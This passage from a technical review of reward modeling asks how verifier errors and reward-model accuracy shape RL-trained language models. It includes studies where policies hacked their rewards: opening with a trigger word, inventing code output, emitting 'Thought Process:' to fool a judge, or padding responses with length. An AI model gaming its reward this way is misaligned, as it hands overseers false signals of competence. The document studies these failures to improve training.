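*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyzes random errors in GRPO, a popular form of policy gradient. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the paper's simplified model, the share of wrong responses shrinks to zero if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero, and grows if $J$ is negative.

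They tested this on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. Each result is an average over five runs:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

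The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether training with errors would eventually catch up. At $J = 0.3$, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can produce this difference. The policy gradient defined at the start would not, because its average update depends only on $J$.

On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts 4% of responses, while the one with only false positives accepts 74%. Rewards vary less in the first case, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the updates larger. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, the policy learns about 1.25 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives. By the same calculation, at equal $J$, random false positives are worse than random false negatives on problems that the policy solves less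 than half the time, and the order reverses on easier problems.

With a KL penalty, verifier errors lower the policy's final accuracy instead of only delaying it, because the penalty stops the policy before accuracy reaches 100%. The earlier formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\lambda}$. With $p = 0.2$ and a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.2$, a perfect verifier gives an accuracy of 97%, while one with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$ gives 65%. Swapping those two error rates doesn't change $J$, so accuracy stays at 65%. In best-of-N, the swap would lower the limit from 56% to 31%.

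### How much random error training can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and corrupted some of the test results. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for a group of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average test score stayed within 1 point of the 89% from clean training. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than 1 point is possible. At 30%, the score was 2 points below clean training, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

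Reversing the rewards in a group flips the sign of that group's contribution to the update. If this happens to a fraction $f$ of groups, the average update is $1-2f$ times what it would be without reversals, before GRPO limits the size of policy changes. The reversals were random each time a problem came up, so they could cancel out over training.

Reversing individual results did more harm than reversing the same fraction of whole groups. With 10% reversed, the best score was about 4 to 5 points below clean training for individual results, compared with 1 point for whole groups. All these schemes change a response's expected reward equally, but dividing by each group's standard deviation affects the errors differently. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

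Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on competition mathematics when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Systematic false positives are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them more often. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early because right and wrong answers then earned the same reward. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi quote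 final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger word at the start and how much extra reward the word brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the policy's outputs. Reducing the error rate did not always help. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer made training plateau, while a lopsided version with fewer errors made it collapse, probably because aiming slightly off the correct answer was then safer than aiming at it.

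Systematic false negatives usually did less damage than false positives. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy changed its format and ended up performing about as well as it did with clean rewards. The policy learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers in English.

The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept responses opening with a stock phrase. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, half the runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted.

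Many natural false positives are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that developers still reward policies for the share of tests they pass on a common set of Python problems, without checking whether the tests are adequate. In a training study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests of this kind inflated the reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The false credit did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently found no general way to pass the tests with wrong programs.

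### Varying the direction of error at a fixed amount

In most of these comparisons, the amount of error changes along with its direction. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with known answers and introduced errors into the rewards in three stages. They first reversed some rewards at random to set the total amount of error, then shifted the balance between false positives and false negatives, and finally made the rewards depend on the policy's current answers.

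For the same total amount of error, the policy's final accuracy was higher when more of the errors were false negatives rather than false positives. Errors that depended on the policy did more harm than the same amount of independent error. When errors depend on the policy, an answer earns more reward the more often the policy gives it. This speeds up learning if the most common answer is correct, but reinforces the mistake if that answer is wrong.

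A second experiment used rewards that have this dependence naturally. The policy answered each question several times, and every response that agreed with the majority earned a reward. During training, Tan and colleagues replaced some of the incorrect rewards with correct ones:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
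| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that false positives are the main obstacle, which is true for this kind of reward. But majority voting produces more false positives than false negatives, so the table doesn't show that each false positive does more harm. Suppose that 60% of the responses to a question give the same wrong answer and 20% give the correct one. Majority voting then produces three false positives for every false negative, so correcting all the false negatives changes as many rewards as correcting a third of the false positives. In the table, those two corrections have about the same effect. The evidence that the direction of the errors matters when their amounts are equal comes from the first experiment, which used one small model and one kind of task.

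### When underestimates cost as much

Overestimates are not inherently worse than underestimates. In the regret decomposition, underestimating the comparator's responses counts as much as overestimating the optimized policy's. In the example with four responses, a full optimizer with correct scores chooses C. If C is scored 0.35 too low, it chooses B instead and loses 0.3. The same happens if B is scored 0.35 too high.

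In many experiments, overestimates do more harm than underestimates, partly because a prompt usually has many good responses. If a verifier rejects one wording of a correct answer, the policy can use another. But one overrated response is enough to mislead a full optimizer, as with Model 1. Underestimates become harmful when they affect all the good responses, leaving the policy no alternative. Gupta and Joshi report that false negatives covering a whole domain made training plateau.

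Ordinary false negatives can also lower final accuracy. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept wrong answers, but on general science questions they accept only 35% to 58% of correct ones. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting such false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

False negatives can be concentrated on the problems where correct answers are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The policy learns nothing from a group of responses in which none is rewarded. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and training samples eight responses. With no verifier errors, the group contains a rewarded response 34% of the time. With a false negative rate of 49%, this falls to 19%.

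## How well does average accuracy predict the trained policy's quality?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a benchmark. Training a policy against every candidate would be a better test, but it takes far more compute. Several research groups have done this on a small scale and found that accuracy identifies bad reward models and often predicts best-of-N results, but is much less useful for choosing which of several decent reward models to train a policy against.

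### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. They used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, and trained reward models to judge relevance, factuality or completeness. By varying the amount of training, they got accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

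They then trained three sizes of T5, an early Google language model, against these reward models with PPO, stopping a run if the KL divergence passed a limit. Separate grading models scored the results. On all three tasks, the best policy was trained against a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards that suit the task better. But their measurements don't show a consistent mechanism. For the smallest T5, the scores from the reward model that produced the best policy varied more than those from the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality.

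The evidence for the paradox is weak, because the grading models were hardly better than the reward models under test. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, less than one point above the best reward model for each task. The grader may have misjudged a policy that seemed worse. The listed settings also include only one random seed. If ten reward models were equally good for training and the results were noisy, the most accurate one would produce the top-scoring policy only a tenth of the time, and that policy would usually come from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

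### Human votes on nine policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to judge the trained policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each selected a preferred and a less preferred response for every prompt. Frick and colleagues used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each reward model's selections. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

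The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points. The original Llama scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced policies that rated slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, rated lowest.

Ranking accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than the many other benchmark measurements Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they focused on each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. A reward model's accuracy at ranking 20 chat models overall barely predicted the ratings. Scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with them.

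These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 means little. The benchmark also had an advantage over RewardBench, because its human preferences came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors judged the policies on similar prompts.

The experiment also didn't require the reward models to score a policy's own responses as it changed during training, and such scoring is a major source of problems. Instead, it used DPO to train each policy on a fixed set of responses from the original Llama. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

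### The same scores in selection and training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with both best-of-N and PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. They evaluated 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose among 16 responses from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. Across seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

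They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model. The table groups the reward models by how they were related to the policy. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
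| Built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them differed by at most 1.2 points after PPO, and reward models with higher benchmark scores did not tend to produce better policies. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting responses, but PPO against them barely improved the policy.

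Whether accuracy seems to predict the policy's quality depends on which reward models are compared. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. It drops to −0.72 without the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences.

Llama Instruct and Tulu are less mismatched than they sound, because they share the Llama 3.1 base model and tokenize text the same way, though their later training differed. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses from their own lineage, but did not show that this caused the poor PPO results. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the starting policy's responses to the test prompts, so the problem must lie in the training prompts, the responses the policy wrote as it changed, or the training process.

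Two choices in the experiments affect these results. For PPO, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found across a variety of training settings, which can hide a decline late in training. For best-of-16, they generated the responses with a fairly weak model because stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to matter much.

Accuracy doesn't always predict best-of-N performance well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging responses by an individual user's preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with how the models ranked when used in practice. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two other personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

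### Reward model size and reward hacking

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, their report on training NVIDIA's reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 for the smallest model to 95.2 for the largest. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

The largest reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a test of chat responses, when scores were adjusted for length and style. With the smallest reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on this adjustment, and the training curves showed that the policy was raising its reward by writing longer responses. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. The policy trained with it also scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition, while coding results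 differed by less than a point.

Wang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to reward hacking matters more than small differences in RewardBench scores above 90. Their length measurements are evidence that hacking was the problem, but the comparison doesn't show that hacking matters more than accuracy, because the most accurate reward model also produced the best policy. The difference in accuracy was also not small, since a rise from 92.0 to 95.2 removes 40% of the benchmark errors. They also claim, from wider experience in the project, that the highest-scoring reward model need not give the best policy, though they found that low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies.

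### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a clearer example of accuracy failing. They compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. The judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
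| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy earned a reward of 1 when the judge preferred its response to one written in advance by another model, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. On tests of general chat, science, coding and instruction following, the policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

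They trace the difference to *spurious correctness*, a correct verdict reached for a bad reason. In their example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the judge compares a sympathetic response with a cold, clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because that response has bullet points.

Ranking accuracy can't show that a judge prefers a response for a bad reason if a good reason would favor the same response. Suppose the better response has more bullet points in 75% of benchmark pairs. A judge that only counted bullet points would be 75% accurate, about the same as either judge on HelpSteer3. A policy trained against it could then earn more reward by adding bullet points to bad advice. The benchmark contains few responses like that because no policy had yet learned to exploit this judge.

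To measure spurious correctness, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and check whether the judge had identified the same decisive reason. RRM-32B failed this check for 59.0%, 36.7% and 62.4% of its correct verdicts on the three benchmarks, and Qwen3-14B failed it for 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%.

They also trained their own judges. They rewarded one version for every correct verdict and the other, called R-Align, only when its reason was also right. At 8 billion parameters, the two judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks, but R-Align had less spurious correctness on all of them. The policy trained against R-Align averaged 59.7 across eight tests, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained against the other judge. Training on verdicts alone can also make the reasons worse. For Qwen3-14B, it raised accuracy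 on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%.

Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of pairs on which both verdict and reason were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But these figures cover only seven policies. In the published scores, leaving out the RRM-32B run raises accuracy's correlation to between 0.65 and 0.81 and lowers the other measure's to between 0.81 and 0.92. Accuracy was a fair guide for the six judges built from Qwen3 models, but it did not predict the poor performance of the policy trained against RRM-32B.

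The measure also depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations, graded the judges against them and got the best score itself. A check against human graders covered 53 cases and found good agreement. A judge's written reason may differ from what determined its verdict, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the judge is hard to exploit.

### What accuracy leaves out

A reward model with high benchmark accuracy can produce a poor policy when the policy's training prompts differ from the benchmark's. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in training against the reward model lowered the policy's score on a mathematics competition by 2 points. They removed those prompts and later trained the policy on mathematics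 with a verifier instead.

The responses can differ even if the prompts are the same. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares three reward models, one trained on responses from the policy's own model and two trained on responses from other models. All three improved on held-out data of the kind they were trained on, but training on the other models' responses did not improve performance on the final task. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing image captions, even though its benchmark accuracy fell.

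Ranking accuracy also doesn't account for margins. A mistake between two nearly equal responses counts the same as one between an excellent response and a worthless one. Shang and colleagues point out that some mistakes are harmless or even helpful for policy gradient. The size of the gap in proxy reward matters too. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, a correct gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by about 7. A correct gap of 0.001 raises them by only 2%, although both gaps count equally toward accuracy. Razin and colleagues therefore consider both accuracy and reward variance, which is the spread of scores over the policy's likely responses.

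*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where this spread was missing. A scorer built on an 8-billion-parameter model had high accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but late in training it gave nearly the same score to every response in a group. A scorer built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept more spread in its scores and trained the best policy in the comparison. The difference in spread may explain the difference in policy quality, but the check covered only eight groups of four responses, which is too few to establish this.

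Some differences between policies come from the training method rather than the reward model. When Wang and colleagues first trained a policy against their smallest reward model, training remained stable for about 350 steps. They then changed how they averaged the loss over tokens and compressed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1, which limits the effect of extreme scores. With the same reward model, training then remained stable for 950 steps, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. These techniques and a KL penalty made no useful difference with the largest reward model and a different policy.

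Which reward model seems better can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a specially trained judge reached a peak rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the original version of that judge was rated 542 at that step. The specially trained judge therefore produces the better policy if developers keep the best checkpoint, but not if they keep the one from step 460.

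Even a perfect reward model can't improve training on a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were like this, so a more accurate reward model would help only with the other 43%.

### Where accuracy is a good guide

Accuracy should predict policy quality best for best-of-N with small $N$. If a benchmark's pairs come from the reference policy, ranking accuracy equals the rate at which best-of-2 keeps the better response. Best-of-16 moves further from the reference policy, but stays close enough that very rare errors seldom matter. This may be why RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses, predicts best-of-16 performance so well.

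Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models for policy training. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, twelve reward models had the policy's lineage and familiar prompts, and the three that scored 42 or less on the benchmark all produced worse policies than the other nine. Above that level, they advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* recommends also testing how well the reward model picks the best of the policy's own samples, which takes much less compute than a training run.

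## Do measures of error structure predict better than accuracy?

Researchers compare two measures of reward model quality by training a policy against each of several reward models and checking which measure better predicts how much true reward the policies earn. In these experiments, changing which responses and mistakes count toward accuracy often makes it a better predictor, but the gains are usually modest. The coverage coefficient, which is central to the theory, is very hard to estimate for a language model.

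### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten versions of a dataset of about 105,000 preference comparisons, each with a different share of the labels reversed, and trained a reward model on each version. Each model then served as the true reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of true and proxy rewards.

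They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against every reward model, using best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. Their outcome measure is the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivers:

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy the same method produces when it optimizes the true reward. A value of 1 means that the policy trained on the proxy does as well as $\pi_{\text{true}}$, and a negative value means that optimizing the proxy made the policy worse.

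On 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.) Some reward models with similar accuracy had very different outcomes. Wen and colleagues also averaged 1/rank for the policy optimized against the most accurate proxy. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always ranked second would average 0.5, and choosing among the nine proxies at random would give about 0.31.

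Reversing labels at random probably favors accuracy as a predictor, because it mainly changes how much error a reward model has. The ten models made this way may differ little in the kinds of mistakes they make. In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-N outcomes much less well in that test, possibly because the models' accuracies were so close together.

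The correlations are also imprecise, since all 90 pairs come from the same ten reward models. When the researchers varied the KL penalty in PPO, the correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. But the main experiment also used no penalty and gave 0.61, so some of this rise may be noise.

### Equal accuracy, different declines

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy should reveal if true rewards and reward errors were independent and normally distributed, in which case true reward never falls. They computed numerically what share of a gain in proxy reward would be real, but the relationship has a simple form:

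$$\text{share of the gain that is real} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on random pairs and $\pi$ is the number, not a policy. An accuracy of 65% gives a share of 21%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. Under these assumptions, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know.

The best-of-N results did not follow this curve. When the true reward was the reward model trained on unreversed labels, it barely fell, however hard the researchers optimized. When the true reward was the model trained with 15% of labels reversed, optimizing against nearly every proxy eventually lowered it. Pairs from the two cases had similar accuracies, so the difference must come from something that accuracy doesn't measure, such as errors that depend on the true reward.

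### Which responses to test on

If errors matter only on responses the policy gives, testing a reward model on the policy's responses should improve the prediction. Wen and colleagues tried this with responses from four language models, including the Llama model they optimized.

| Source of test responses | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the optimized model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
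| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Llama's own responses gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-N. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard deviation between samples of test responses, which was about 0.04. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the optimized model may be unnecessary.

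However, these responses came from Llama before optimization. Best-of-1,280 and PPO both produce very different responses, so accuracy on ordinary Llama responses may poorly predict accuracy on an optimized policy's responses.

How well accuracy predicted policy performance depended more on the quality of the test responses than on which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward, then built test sets from pairs at chosen positions in the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N performance when the pairs set a preferred response from the middle of the ranking against one from lower down, and PPO performance when they set a preferred response from near the top against one from the middle.

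Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so its policy gives more highly ranked responses and depends more on whether the reward model can recognize them. This is some of the most direct evidence that the location of errors matters. It also means no single test set is best for both methods.

How well accuracy predicts outcomes also depends on which prompts it is measured on. For best-of-N, outcomes on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other four categories. For PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics outcomes was only 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so errors in one category can affect behavior in another.

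### More responses and the size of mistakes

Testing five responses per prompt instead of two allows ten comparisons per prompt. It also allows measures that use more than the order of each pair. Wen and colleagues compared several:

| Measure | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
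| Pearson correlation between proxy and true scores | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| True reward of the top-scored response of the five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chatterjee's rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The extra responses helped slightly. For a fixed total number of responses, using more per prompt usually worked better than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of noisy pairwise labels, more responses per prompt helped predict best-of-N results when there were enough labels, but made no significant difference for PPO.

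Measures that use the size of the scores did hardly any better than accuracy measured on the same five responses. Pearson correlation gives more weight to large differences in score, and the top-of-five measure uses only the response that best-of-5 would select. Both were within 0.02 of accuracy. Calibration error, which measures how well a given gap in score matches the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, was a poor predictor.

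In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) compared measures on existing reward models instead of models with artificial label noise. The data came from PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues in which reward models score 32 responses to each prompt. Viola measured each model's best-of-32 regret, which is how much is lost by choosing the response it scores highest, and then calculated how well four statistics ranked the models by that regret. The figures are median Kendall rank correlations over five sets of prompts. Kendall's correlation tends to be lower than Spearman's on the same data.

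| Statistic | Correlation with low regret |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt | 0.86 |
| Score correlation within each prompt, then averaged | 0.82 |
| Misranking weighted by the gap in true reward | 0.66 |
| Score correlation over all prompts together | 0.64 |

For each response, the gap-weighted statistic takes the largest true-reward gap among the pairs in which the reward model misranks that response, then averages these gaps across responses. It was a worse predictor than plain accuracy. But because it keeps only the largest gap for each response, one serious mistake counts as much as thirty equally serious ones, although thirty are more likely to affect the selection. The result therefore isn't strong evidence against measuring the size of mistakes.

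The weakest statistic combines scores from different prompts, so it also reflects shared offsets, which don't affect the choice of response.

Viola also calculated the largest regret consistent with each statistic. With 32 responses, a correlation over all prompts does not rule out any level of regret unless it is above 0.95. Of all the statistics for 70 combinations of a reward model and a prompt set, only one ruled out the largest possible regret. Accuracy still predicted actual regret well, because real reward models' errors are not arranged in the most damaging way.

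### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues modified the accuracy metric to ignore mistakes that are unlikely to affect policy gradient training. In their theory, a response that scores below the policy's current average usually loses probability, so ranking it above a better response often does no harm.

Each test example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more others, $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if $y^+$ has the highest score. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts it as correct if

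$$\max_k \hat r(x, y^-_k) < \max\big\{\hat r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average proxy reward of the initial policy's responses to the prompt. A misranking counts as a mistake only if at least one of the worse responses scores at or above this average.

Shang and colleagues also tested *weighted* versions of both measures. Each example's weight is proportional to the product of its responses' probabilities under the initial policy, adjusted for length. The idea is that errors on very unlikely responses have little effect on training.

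The earlier four-response example shows how these changes can affect a comparison. Model 1 gives the worthless response D the top score, and Model 2 swaps the two most common responses, A and B. The table uses all six pairs of responses, first counting the pairs equally and then weighting them by the reference probabilities, without the length adjustment.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equal weights | 50% | 83% |
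| Accuracy, weighted | 99.7% | 51.6% |
| Harm-aware accuracy, equal weights | 50% | 100% |
| Harm-aware accuracy, weighted | 99.7% | 100% |
| Full optimizer's regret | 0.9 | 0 |

Model 2 scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, both below its average score of 0.63, so harm-aware accuracy doesn't count its swap of the two. Model 1 scores D at 1, well above its average of 0.61, so its mistakes still count. In ordinary weighted accuracy, Model 1's mistakes barely count because D is so rare, and Model 1 gets the higher score even though it is the wrong reward model to choose.

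Harm-aware accuracy can also miss harmful errors. If a reward model scores both the best response and a worse one below average, the measure counts the pair as correct whichever scores higher, even though training will probably make both responses less likely.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test these measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They chose reward models that covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and they trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method. Another reward model, ArmoRM, simulated the true reward.

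Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave an increase closer to the best available than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Results were similar with another prompt dataset, with another simulated true reward, and when a GPT model judged the policies.

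But the predictions were still poor. Spearman correlations were below 0.4 for every measure, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.4 is roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so results from one language model can't show that a measure works at all. The repeated improvement across settings is better evidence, although the settings are not fully independent.

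These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues reported for PPO. One plausible reason is that the 13 reward models differed in training data and design, not mainly in label noise.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcomes much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's training set. Shang and colleagues think that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses, and that rankings contain too little information about true reward for any measure based on them to predict the outcomes very well.

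### Weights from the initial policy

Weighting responses by their probability under the initial model did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor. Shang and colleagues conclude that unlikely responses in the test set are not a main reason why ordinary accuracy predicts poorly. The result is also evidence against reweighting an existing benchmark toward likely responses as an easy way to improve it.

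It is much weaker evidence against the theory of coverage. The regret decomposition depends on errors averaged over the *optimized* policy's responses, and weights based on those responses can be very different from weights based on the initial policy's. Best-of-1,000 with Model 1, for example, gives D 63% of the time and C nearly all of the rest. Weighting pairs by how often that policy produces them puts almost all the weight on the pair of C and D, and Model 1's accuracy falls from 99.7% to about 0%.

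The length adjustment also removes most of the differences in probability between responses. Shang and colleagues used the geometric average of a response's token probabilities, partly for numerical stability and to avoid giving long responses almost no weight. If two 200-token responses have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6 per token, the first is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the second, but its adjusted probability is only 11% higher. The experiment therefore hardly tested weighting by actual probability, even under the initial policy.

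Reweighting only changes how much each response in the test set counts, so it can't reveal the optimized policy's most common mistake if the test set has no examples of it.

### Testing by optimization

Another approach is to optimize a little and see what goes wrong. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for 14 reward models on mathematics problems, with correct answers as the true reward. They ran best-of-N with up to 1,024 samples, fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the true and proxy rewards, and defined the *degree of overoptimization* as

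$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d) - g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

where $f$ is the true-reward curve, $g$ is the proxy-reward curve, $d$ is the distance $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the reference policy, and $k$ is the largest distance measured. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is zero. It measures reward error on the responses that optimization selects, instead of on a fixed collection.

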